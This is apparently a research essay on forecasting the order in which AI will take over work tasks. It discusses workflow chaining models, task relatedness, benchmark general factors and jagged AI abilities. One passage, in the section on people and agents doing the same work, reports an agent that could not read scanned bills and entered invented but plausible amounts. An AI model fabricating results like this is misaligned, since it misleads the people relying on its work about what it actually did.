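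Tasks that differ only slightly in wording are harder to find. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) uses embeddings to find the closest matches between older and newer lists of tasks, then uses a language model to classify whether they are the same task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) starts with tasks that share a detailed work activity, then uses a model to select those that people carry out in a similar way with similar skills. A researcher could use either method to merge duplicates before calculating density, and could also report the score with and without duplicates to show how much of the apparent success came from them.

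Duplicates can affect models that learn from examples even more. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Occupations to Tasks*, trained a language model to predict from a task's wording whether machines would replace people, help them or do neither. Five experts supplied the correct answers for about 13,000 tasks. On three task lists combined, the model reached an F1 score of 0.79, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.59. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.

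However, Xu and colleagues had enlarged their data by having GPT-4 reword many of the tasks. They describe no step to keep a task and its reworded version together when they split the data into training and test sets. If some pairs were separated, the model could have partly recognized tasks it had already seen. One sign of this is that its precision rose sharply when they enlarged the data fourfold, which they took as a warning of overfitting. Even without this problem, the test would only show that the model can imitate experts' opinions about the next decade, and those opinions may be wrong.

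### Comparing many units instead of one AI

Even with clean data, a test with a single AI task set can't easily separate relatedness from difficulty, because each task enters only once. The entries also aren't independent, since if one new model adds 200 tasks to the set in the same month, they are more like one event than 200. Repeating the test from several start dates would help, but Anthropic's published records only began in early 2025.

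One alternative is to treat each AI model as a separate unit of analysis. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates ability profiles for several AI systems and compares them with what different work activities require. A researcher with similar profiles for several dates could test whether models that were already good at tasks related to a given task became able to do it sooner. The task would be equally difficult for all of them, so difficulty couldn't explain the result. But there are only a few leading developers, and they learn from each other's successes. If one company found a good way to train models on contracts, its competitors might well copy it within months, whatever their own models had been good at before.

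Occupations would provide far more units. Many occupations involve editing documents, and AI is about equally good at editing in all of them. If people started using AI for editing sooner in occupations that already used it for related work, that would be evidence that relatedness affects use. Finding enough data is difficult. Chat records usually don't include the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues' survey does, but it is too small to show when people began using AI for detailed activities, and splitting the answers by occupation would leave even fewer for each activity. Anthropic has linked survey answers to chat records, and could eventually provide enough data by doing this again with many more people.

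A test could also compare countries, since Anthropic now publishes Claude use by place as well as by task. It would be much like the earlier tests on exports, but it would have to allow for differences between countries in income, language and the kinds of work people do.

Firms are probably the best unit to study, since they most resemble the units in earlier relatedness studies. *Machine learning to assess relatedness* describes training a separate model for each product to predict which firms would export it five years later, which requires data on many firms. The equivalent for AI would be a monthly record of the tasks each business customer gives to an agent. AI companies already have much of this data, so one of them could run the test and publish the results without revealing what any customer does.

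## Predicting a task's automation from its neighbors in the workflow

Relatedness forecasts treat two tasks as close if they draw on the same skills, but tasks can also affect each other through their order in a workflow. For example, a data scientist finds data, builds an analysis and drafts a report. Finding data and drafting a report take rather different skills, but if AI does all three steps, it can go from one to the next without anyone checking its work in between. If that saves enough time, AI may spread along a workflow rather than from one task to similar ones.

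Contract review can help us tell these two patterns apart, unlike software testing, which both resembles coding and comes straight after it. Once AI reviews contracts, a forecast based on relatedness would put similar reading tasks next, such as reviewing insurance policies. A forecast based on the workflow would pick the legal team's next step with the contract, such as entering the renewal date in a calendar.

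Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, is an economic model of processes whose steps depend on one another. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's summary: if any one step fails, the whole process fails, so making one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. For example, a process with two steps that each succeed half the time works 25% of the time. Raising the first step's success rate to 100% doubles that, and it also doubles the gain from any later improvement to the second step.

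### How an AI chain works

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues use this idea to work out which steps a firm should give to AI. The firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps, each of which is roughly what O*NET calls a task. It can handle a step in three ways:

- By hand: a worker does the step without AI, which takes a time m.
- Augmented: AI attempts the step, and a worker writes the request and checks the result, which takes a time c per attempt. If AI succeeds with probability q, the worker needs 1 ÷ q attempts on average, so the expected time is c ÷ q.
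- Automated: AI does the step and goes straight on to the next one, with no check in between.

A run of consecutive AI steps is an AI chain. The worker checks only the output of the last step, so that step is augmented and the earlier ones are automated. If any step fails, AI has to repeat the whole chain. A chain from step j to step k therefore takes an expected time of:

chain(j,k) = c(k) ÷ [q(j) × … × q(k)]

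In this model, a firm can't automate a single step in isolation, because a worker would have to check the result. Adding a step to the start of a chain makes failure more likely but doesn't require another check.

To find the quickest arrangement, let T(k) be the shortest expected time to finish the first k steps, with T(0) = 0. Then:

T(k) = min{ T(k−1) + m(k), min over j ≤ k of [T(j−1) + chain(j,k)] }

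The worker either does step k by hand or ends a chain there, and the chain can start at step k or any earlier step.

Suppose three steps take 4, 1 and 6 minutes by hand. Checking takes 2 minutes, and AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Augmenting a step then takes 2 ÷ 0.9 = 2.22 minutes, which is quicker than doing the first or third step by hand but slower than doing the second. If the firm chose the quicker method for each step separately, the total would be 2.22 + 1 + 2.22 = 5.44 minutes. The rule finds a better arrangement:

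- T(1) = 2.22, with step 1 augmented.
- T(2) = 2 ÷ 0.81 = 2.47, with one chain over steps 1 and 2. Doing step 2 by hand would make it 3.22.
- T(3) = 2 ÷ 0.729 = 2.74, with one chain over all three steps.

So the firm should give step 2 to AI, although a person can do that step in less than half the time. Doing it by hand would break the chain, and the worker would have to check AI's output twice instead of once.

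The full chain can take less than 5.44 minutes even if AI fails at step 2 more often than not. If we change only AI's success probability at that step, to q, the chain takes 2.47 ÷ q minutes, which is less than 5.44 as long as q is above about 0.45. With q at 0.45, augmenting step 2 on its own would take about 4.4 minutes. If instead AI's success rate on the neighboring steps, 1 and 3, fell to 30%, it would be quickest to do everything by hand, in 11 minutes, even though AI would still succeed at step 2 90% of the time.

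A firm can also give a step to AI because it lies between two others. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, the first step takes 25 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds at it 95% of the time. The second takes 6 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third is easy for AI. If the workflow had only the last two steps, the firm would do the second by hand. With all three steps, having AI do them as a single chain takes 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 if the firm chose the best method for each step separately. The firm accepts AI's frequent failures at the second step because that is the only way to avoid spending 25 minutes on the first.

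Demirer and colleagues prove that, no matter how much better people are than AI at a step, the step could have neighbors that make AI the cheaper choice for it. They also prove that making AI more reliable at the step or its neighbors never moves the step from AI back to a person. Both results apply only to a step and its two neighbors, with the rest of the workflow held fixed.

The time it takes to check an automated step doesn't enter the formula, so work that is slow to check could be automated early if the next step is quick to check. This is the least convincing part of the model, because it assumes that a check at the end will catch a mistake made anywhere in the chain. An error in the data can easily go unnoticed in a well-written report. Demirer and colleagues respond that checking could take longer for longer chains without changing the basic logic, as long as the extra checking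 takes less time than the added step would take on its own. The model also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If AI misreads the same clause of a contract every time, repeating the chain won't help.

Over a longer period, firms can also change which tasks make up each job. Demirer and colleagues assume that pay rises with the skills a job requires, so a job's cost is its total skill multiplied by its total time. In one example, a step done by hand takes 5 units of time and 5 of skill, for a cost of 25. Checking AI's work takes 1 unit of each, but AI succeeds only once in eight attempts, so the step takes 8 units of time and costs 8. The firm chooses AI even though it is slower. Wages can therefore affect the order in which tasks go to AI, and neither similarity nor sequence accounts for this effect.

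### Clustered and scattered steps

If chains save time, the order of the steps that AI does well and badly matters. Suppose a workflow has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, no chain saves time, and the firm does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come first, one chain covers both in 12.2 minutes, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. AI therefore does half of the steps in the second workflow and none in the first, although both contain the same work.

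Demirer and colleagues call this scattering fragmentation and propose an index for it. If all steps take equally long to check, and none is quicker to do by hand than to check, the order of the steps affects the index only through this sum:

sum over neighboring steps of q(i−1) × q(i)

The higher the sum, the less fragmented the workflow. The index provably lies between a quarter and five quarters of the lowest possible cost. This guarantee is quite loose, since two workflows with the same index could differ up to fivefold in that cost.

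For real data, they use a simpler version. If a workflow has m steps, of which k are exposed to AI, and the exposed steps form r separate runs, then:

fragmentation = (m − k + r) ÷ m

In a five-step workflow with two adjacent exposed steps, the value is (5 − 2 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the exposed steps are not adjacent, it is 1.

Fragmentation is a problem for forecasts based on average exposure. Two occupations can have the same share of exposed tasks but very different amounts of AI use if those tasks are consecutive in only one of them.

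### Other ways tasks depend on each other

Tasks can be linked by more than their sequence, and some of these other links imply a different order of automation. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also multiply the quality of tasks together, but they link the tasks through the worker's time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, which changes how much the firm would gain from automating those too. This affects all of a worker's tasks, wherever they come in the workflow. Firms may then have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly.

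Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, assumes that doing a task makes people better at related ones. A lawyer might keep reading contracts herself, even if AI could read them, because reading them helps her negotiate. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then changes output very little, and firms fully adopt the automation only when machines can do the rest of the group. People would therefore keep doing the first task until AI could also do the second, whereas in a chain, automating one task makes firms more likely to automate the next.

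Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, link tasks through the data that automated tasks produce, which improve the machines already doing those tasks and help automate new ones. This link is closer to relatedness than to the order of tasks in a workflow, since data from one task could help with a similar task in a different workflow.

Links between tasks can also delay automation. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied how the telephone company AT&T replaced its operators with automatic switching. They conclude that a task can be a bottleneck when it interacts with many others. Even after AT&T had dealt with those interactions, automatic switching paid off only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew.

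### Three tests on recorded AI use

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the chaining model. They used human ratings of O*NET tasks to determine which tasks are exposed to AI, and the Claude chats that Handa and colleagues had classified to determine which tasks people use it for. They counted a task as "AI-executed" if it appears in those chats, whether the chats are mostly automation or augmentation, unless Anthropic had withheld or couldn't classify all of the task's chats. By this definition, AI executes 2,347 of 17,925 tasks, or 13%. O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, order the tasks in each of 872 occupations.

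Demirer and colleagues also used a second set of workflows, which people had put in order. The American Productivity & Quality Center, a membership organization, publishes lists of the steps in business processes such as purchasing, in the order practitioners do them. The sample has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The lists contain no information about AI, so the researchers used text embeddings to match each step to the most similar O*NET task and copied that task's labels. Only 15% of steps had a close enough match. The researchers treated the rest as neither exposed nor AI-executed, which left 4% of all steps labeled AI-executed.

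The first prediction is that AI-executed steps occur in runs. In the O*NET sample, the average run was 1.45 steps long, longer than in 1,000 versions with each occupation's tasks shuffled. In the business processes, the average was 1.16, compared with 1.09 for random orders. This clustering is unlikely to be due to chance, but the runs are short. With an average of 1.45, at least 55% of runs contain only one step, and in the chaining model a single step can't be automated.

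The second prediction is that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighboring ones. To compare similar steps, Demirer and colleagues used 10,708 O*NET tasks from detailed work activities that occur in more than one occupation. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a task was to be AI-executed when a nearby task was:

| Nearby task that is AI-executed | All tasks | Within major occupation groups | Within minor occupation groups | Within the same work activity |
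|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Just before | 11 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Just after | 11 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Two steps after | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

About half of the effect in the first column disappears when the comparison is within similar occupations or activities. The remaining 4 to 6 points are statistically significant and fairly large, given that AI executes only 13% of tasks overall. Tasks two steps away have almost no effect after these adjustments. This fits the chaining model, since a run of average length rarely reaches that far.

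The result is much weaker for automation. When Demirer and colleagues counted only tasks whose chats were mostly automation, the neighbor effect within the same work activity fell to about 1 point and was no longer significant. Only 4% of tasks met this stricter definition, which may be too few to detect an effect. So far, the evidence shows that AI use clusters among neighboring tasks, but it doesn't show that automation does.

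The business processes support the third prediction, that workflows with scattered exposure use AI less. With the share of exposed steps held constant, workflows one standard deviation higher on the fragmentation index had a share of AI-executed steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In the O*NET sample, the difference was only 0.01 to 0.09 and not distinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only where people have recorded the order of the whole workflow. This is plausible, but the estimate for business processes also depends a lot on how closely they required steps to match O*NET tasks. As they varied that requirement, the estimate stayed negative but ranged from −0.11 to −0.63.

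### Sequence or similarity

The most obvious weakness of these tests is that a language model labeled which O*NET tasks are neighbors. If it tended to place tasks on similar topics next to each other, the neighbor effect might just reflect how related the tasks are.

Demirer and colleagues checked the model's orders in several ways. Ten other prompts, each worded from a different angle, gave broadly similar orders and the same main results. The researchers also shuffled the steps of 345 short business processes and had the model put them back in order. It placed 70% of consecutive pairs in the right direction, compared with 50% for guessing, and recovered the whole order for 24% of the processes. On organizations' records of 215,715 real cases, such as traffic fines and hospital visits, it ordered 79% of all pairs correctly. Accuracy varied a lot between processes, and was 49% on one university's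 domestic travel claims, partly because the model put "Request Payment" first. In the records, this is the second-to-last step, when the finance system requests the payout.

These results are fairly good for the order of tasks, but the neighbor test depends on which tasks are next to each other. A model can put two steps in the right order and still wrongly place three others between them. Random mistakes of this kind would usually hide a real neighbor effect, but mistakes that place similar tasks together could create a false one.

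Which tasks are neighbors also depends on which tasks the list includes. O*NET gives allergists 16 tasks, four of which are AI-executed, and none of those four are next to each other. If we keep only the tasks that at least half of allergists do every hour, seven remain, and two of the AI-executed ones become neighbors. Demirer and colleagues repeated their tests with twelve shorter lists. The estimated effect of an immediate neighbor was positive in 65 of 66 cases, though often not significant for the shortest lists. Runs of AI-executed tasks were longer than the average for random orders in 11 of the 12 lists, but clearly longer in only four.

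Another possible explanation is that neighboring tasks share a cause that the data don't measure. People in some occupations may be keener on AI, and Bick and colleagues found that workers who use it for some tasks are more likely to use it for others. But this would raise AI use across the whole occupation, not just in adjacent tasks. The effect two steps away is near zero, and the effect of immediate neighbors is stronger in the real task orders than in random orders of the same tasks. Both results are good evidence against this explanation.

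It is much harder to rule out a cause that neighbors share but more distant tasks don't. For example, analyzing data and writing up the results are neighboring tasks, and both involve working with text and numbers on a computer. AI might do both because it is good at each of them separately. The comparison within work activities accounts for the kind of step a task is, but not for how similar the task is to its neighbors. The chat classifier could produce the same effect by confusing similar tasks, if the language model places those tasks side by side.

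The order of steps in the business processes doesn't come from a language model, but similarity between neighboring steps is still a problem. One process lists evaluating acquisition, merger, de-merger and divestiture options in a row. Demirer and colleagues point out that these are alternatives, not successive steps. Because their wording is similar, they could easily match the same O*NET task and get the same label. If that label were "AI-executed", they would count as a run of four AI-executed steps, although no firm would pass the result of one to the next.

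These data don't show actual chains, because each label combines the chats of many people. Two neighboring tasks can both count as AI-executed even if nobody ever gave both to AI in one request. Adding a measure of how similar each task is to its neighbors would help. If a task's neighbors still predicted whether AI executes it when they had little in common with it, the case that sequence matters would be much stronger.

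### From neighbors to a forecast

The tests also compare tasks at a single point in time, so they give no direct evidence of which tasks were automated first. If AI both analyzes the data and drafts the report, we can't tell whether one use led to the other or people started using it for both at about the same time. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

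Their results do justify testing workflow neighbors as an additional predictor. A forecaster would count how many of each candidate task's immediate neighbors are already in the AI task set, then check whether the count improves a forecast based on density, difficulty and exposure. The improvement might be modest. If the 5-point difference in the table also applied to entry into the set, an AI neighbor would raise a task's chance of entering from perhaps 13% to 18%, and most predictions based on neighbors would still be wrong.

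Chaining could also make the order of automation less clear. When AI becomes reliable enough for a longer chain, a firm may hand over several steps at once, which also matters for early warning. A forecast that ranked those steps first, second and third would be neither right nor wrong about their order. The model covers only what happens within a workflow, so a forecaster would need something else to predict whether AI will reach legal work before accounting.

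The predictions differ most for small tasks between two steps AI already does, such as copying figures from one system into another or renaming a file before sending it on. If a person can do such a task faster than they can check AI's work, a forecast that considers each task separately would have it automated late. A forecast based on relatedness would probably do the same if the task has little in common with the steps around it. The chaining model would have it automated early, because doing it by hand means stopping AI partway through the workflow. Researchers could use agent logs to find out which prediction is right, since the logs can record both the steps an agent takes and the points where a person steps in.

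## Whether AI abilities cluster as human skills do

Relatedness forecasts base their measure of closeness on people, so they assume that AI abilities cluster roughly as human skills do, which is clearly not always true. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent, Manus, that failed a data analysis task because it couldn't get through the folders to the files it needed. When a person fetched the files, Manus did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. Human analysts who can do such an analysis can almost always find the files too.

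### Why closeness may differ for AI

Human skills cluster partly because people learn them together. Schools teach algebra and physics to the same pupils, and a pupil with a talent for one often has a talent for the other. Accountants then get practice at everything their job involves. Adults also share basic abilities that AI may lack. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* notes that O*NET's skills mostly leave out these abilities, because the skills cover what distinguishes one worker from another.

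AI systems get their abilities from training, which can link quite different professions through the text a model learns from. Training can also link tasks through feedback. Because a computer can check whether a program runs or an equation balances, a developer can have a model practice both tasks millions of times. That is harder with tasks a computer can't easily check, such as striking the right tone in a letter to an angry client.

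Whether an agent can do a task may depend more on the format of the input than on the subject. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied were fairly good at processing data with programs but had trouble reading numbers from scanned bills, though a bookkeeper would consider both part of the same job.

### Easy for people, hard for AI

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that AI is often weak at things people find easy. One explanation is that our ancestors depended on sight and movement for so long that evolution made nearly everyone good at them, while mathematics is so recent that people differ greatly in it. If this is right, the tasks people differ most in should be comparatively easy for AI, because evolution has had little time to make the human brain efficient at them.

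Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this idea into a score for about 19,000 O*NET tasks. Three AI models rated each task on four factors:

- how much people's performance varies
- how much training data exists
- how much the task depends on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words
- how large an advantage the human brain has over a neural network

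The index is the average of the four. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers have some of the highest scores, and riggers and power-line repairers some of the lowest. Graphic designers and logistics analysts share few job skills, so a forecast based on how related human skills are would probably not group them together.

The index has a correlation of 0.72 with a widely used set of exposure scores, but both come from asking AI models to rate O*NET tasks, so the correlation is weaker support than it seems. Schaal compared the index with other indices and with wages, but not with the order in which AI took on tasks. The ratings for tacit knowledge were also negatively correlated with those for the other three factors, so averaging the four hides part of the pattern.

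Recent tests fit the paradox best in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Yet models of this kind now contribute to proofs of famous mathematical problems, work that very few people can do.

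Kelly and colleagues also measured how reliably success carries over between nearly identical tasks. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and gave each question to the models several times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got every variant right every time in only 85.8% of families. Someone who can count the mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in the next, so even between such similar tasks, success seems to carry over less reliably for AI than for people.

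The exam doesn't show how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong and the mistake looked absurd. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures.

Other tests also point to vision, however. In *TuringSpace* (2026), models had to solve puzzles by clicking and dragging objects on a screen. Perception caused 57.1% of failures, and interaction with the screen only 7.4%. Even in puzzles meant to test reasoning, such as mentally folding an object, misreading the picture caused 35 of 63 failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested 24 models on intuitive questions about images, attributes 53% of failures to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning.

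In software testing, a model could do well at one task and badly at another that people consider nearly identical. Checking that a function returns the right number is close to coding for both people and models. Checking that a menu doesn't cover the "Buy" button is also an ordinary part of a tester's job, but a model that misjudges which object is in front may do it badly. This gap may not last, since some developers have evidently made more progress with vision than others. In *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and perception errors made up most of the difference.

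### The same work done differently

Wang and colleagues compared how people and agents do the same work. They recorded 48 workers and four agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The two groups appeared to work alike, sharing 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order.

People and agents carried out the steps differently. People used spreadsheets, slide editors and drawing tools, while agents used code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and logos. When Wang and colleagues compared the steps in finer detail, agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who used code and only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't.

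Whether a program can do two tasks may therefore be a better guide to how close they are for an agent than whether they require the same skills. Wang and colleagues class both cleaning a spreadsheet and coding a website as readily programmable, though the two tasks belong to quite different jobs. By this standard, financial modeling might be closer to coding than its place in O*NET suggests. Reviewing a contract would be further from coding if the contract were a scan with handwritten changes in the margin.

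The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, mainly because of steps that are hard to program. One agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills entered invented but plausible amounts. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged this by rewarding results without checking how the model reached them. These agents were from 2025, so the failure rates are out of date, but the tendency to turn everything into a program may well have persisted.

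People are also poor judges of which tasks are closely related for AI. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models didn't always fit their expectations. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

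That result comes from models that are now old, but it suggests that the relatedness of human skills could predict AI use better than it predicts AI capability. If people see AI write good code, they may give it tasks they consider similar, whether or not it can do them. Those tasks would then appear in chat records in the order a relatedness forecast predicts, even though the AI would fail at some of them.

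### Evidence for a general ability

So far the evidence suggests that a model's abilities are scattered. Comparisons between models make abilities look clustered, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed July 2026 scores on twelve benchmarks for 421 configurations of AI models, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79. Among the 96 configurations with a score on all twelve, a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people's test results and call the shared part a general factor.

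Other studies also find a general factor but disagree about which other factors exist. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the first such study, which found a more moderate mean correlation of 0.56 and identified three factors.

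*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, but also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. This apparent exception could easily be chance, because the study accepted correlations based on as few as five models.

Zhu also tested how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another. Four of the twelve are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or jobs that take several steps with tools. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted it from the other eleven:

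| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three separate factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

Most of the predictive accuracy comes from a model's average score. Knowing which kinds of test the model is good at adds about four points with linear methods, which fitted best, but makes predictions worse with methods that use decision trees. This favors the rival hypothesis that AI improves at nearly everything at once, although the analysis described each model's strengths with only three factors, which is coarse. The predictions for each economic benchmark also used scores on the other three, and Zhu didn't run the harder test of hiding all four together.

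One result that Zhu cites gives relatedness some support. Wan and colleagues built benchmarks around particular occupations and compared them with generic ones on ten models. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted scores on professional work at least as well as the generic ones did.

Much of the general factor may come from the passage of time, because newer models tend to be better at both coding and law. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate in the same way, since both grow with age. Release date explains about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points.

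A strong general factor is also compatible with very uneven abilities. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on algebra, and 20%, 30% and 40% on reading scans. The correlation between the two tests is 0.98, so one general factor explains nearly all the differences between the models. Yet every model is far worse at reading scans than at algebra. A forecaster who wants to know which tasks agents will automate first therefore needs more than the general factor, which only describes which models are better.

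Models seem to share weaknesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. So the simplest version of the rival hypothesis, which assumes one general level of ability and a difficulty for each task, could be roughly right if difficulty means how hard a task is for AI. Human exam grades and years of training would be poor measures of that.

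### Predicting success from what a task demands

A forecaster could estimate how difficult a task is for AI by comparing what the task requires with what a model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social sciences, from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high). A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

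In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4, even though its ability exceeds the demand on the other three scales. Comparing averages would not predict this failure, since the model's abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

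Zhou and colleagues then trained a random forest for each of 15 models to predict from these ratings which questions the model would get right. The AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks (0.5 is chance), 0.81 when they withheld whole tasks from the forests' training data, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. So the ratings predict performance on unfamiliar work fairly well, but less well as the work gets less familiar. For the models trained to reason step by step, which are the most like current ones, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 between familiar tasks and withheld benchmarks.

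The study also tested text embeddings, which some relatedness forecasts use. A random forest that used word embeddings of the questions instead of the ratings had an AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks but only 0.74 on withheld ones. Similar wording was therefore a worse guide to new tasks than similar demands, though the embeddings were a simple kind and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

Some of the predictor's accuracy comes from factors that have little to do with ability. One of the 18 scales measures how unusual a question is and another measures how long it takes. The predictor also used a rating of how easy the answer is to guess. Multiple-choice questions are easier to get right than open ones, but office workers' tasks are seldom multiple-choice.

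The ability profiles also give a hint of how AI abilities cluster. Knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and working out what people believe. Few people would expect studying algebra to improve someone's understanding of others. Data on human jobs would miss this kind of link, but it may not hold up, because Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 questions on social understanding.

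*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* applies a similar method to real jobs. It profiles six AI systems on 18 capabilities and uses judgments from 410 employees in six fields about how much each capability matters to their work. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, which again suggests that the systems share strengths and weaknesses. But the employees' activities drew on much the same core of capabilities. If most office work needs that core, comparing profiles won't help much to predict the order in which tasks will be automated.

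The employees rated how important each skill was to their job, not how much of it the job required. A lawyer and a receptionist might both give reading comprehension the highest rating, though the lawyer reads merger agreements and the receptionist reads delivery notes. The scores can help an organization decide what to try first, but they don't measure how likely a system is to succeed.

### Distance from what a model knows

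Researchers call uneven performance of this kind jagged intelligence. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives it a simple mathematical form. Tasks lie along a line, and the correct answers change along it in a random walk, so nearby tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the known points on either side. For a task at position x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is:

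error(x) = (x − a) × (b − x) ÷ (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them. In a gap of length 2, the largest error is 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. In a gap of length 8, it is 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2. The error depends on the distance to the known points on both sides, so a task at distance 1 from its nearest known point has an error of 0.5 in the short gap and 1 × 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 in the long one. Density similarly counts all the related activities that are present, not just the closest.

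The model also explains why users run into failures more often than average figures suggest. If gaps of 2 and 8 alternate, the average gap is 5. But 80% of tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average task lies in a gap of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Doubling the number of known points shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer ones. The AI is then better at everything between the points but as uneven as before, which roughly matches the benchmark results.

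Gans's model assumes that nearby tasks have similar answers, so it can't show whether relatedness works for AI, and Gans didn't test it on data. The model also doesn't specify what makes tasks nearby. If a forecaster arranged tasks along the line by human job skills, a task placed between two known points might belong somewhere else. Gans mentions a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

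Even with the right line, AI ability wouldn't spread from one task to the next in the basic version of the model, because new known points fall at random. They are as likely to fall in the middle of a long gap as beside an existing point. Ability would spread step by step only if developers trained AI on tasks close to those it already did.

### Measuring relatedness from AI results

A researcher could calculate the distances between tasks from AI's own results instead of from human jobs. They would give many models the same tasks, record how often each model succeeds at each task, and correlate the success rates for every pair of tasks. If the models that are unusually good at writing code are also unusually good at writing tests, those two tasks are close for AI. The correlation would replace human proximity in the density formula.

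Zhu's table of scores is the right kind of data, but its columns are twelve benchmarks, and a forecast requires scores on work tasks. Covering O*NET's 332 intermediate activities with 20 test tasks each would take 6,640 tasks. Testing 100 models just once on each task would produce 664,000 attempts to grade. Automatic grading would make this affordable for tasks such as coding, but a person would have to grade tasks such as writing negotiation letters.

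The general factor would then make it hard to rank candidate tasks by density. Suppose every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.8, and 30 of the 100 other tasks are already in the AI task set. Each candidate's density is (30 × 0.8) ÷ (100 × 0.8) = 0.3, so all the candidates tie. Real correlations would vary a little, but much of that variation might only reflect differences in how noisy the tests are.

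The remedy is to remove general ability first. Let g be a model's average success across all tasks, and r the ordinary correlation. The partial correlation of tasks i and j measures whether models that are better at i than their general ability suggests are also better at j:

partial(i,j) = [r(i,j) − r(i,g) × r(j,g)] ÷ √{[1 − r(i,g)²] × [1 − r(j,g)²]}

Imagine that coding, testing and contract review each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. Coding has a correlation of 0.85 with testing and 0.79 with contract review, which looks like almost no difference. The partial correlations are (0.85 − 0.81) ÷ 0.19 = 0.21 for testing and (0.79 − 0.81) ÷ 0.19 = −0.11 for contract review. Now testing is clearly closer to coding. (Density needs weights that aren't negative, so the researcher would probably count contract review's link as zero.)

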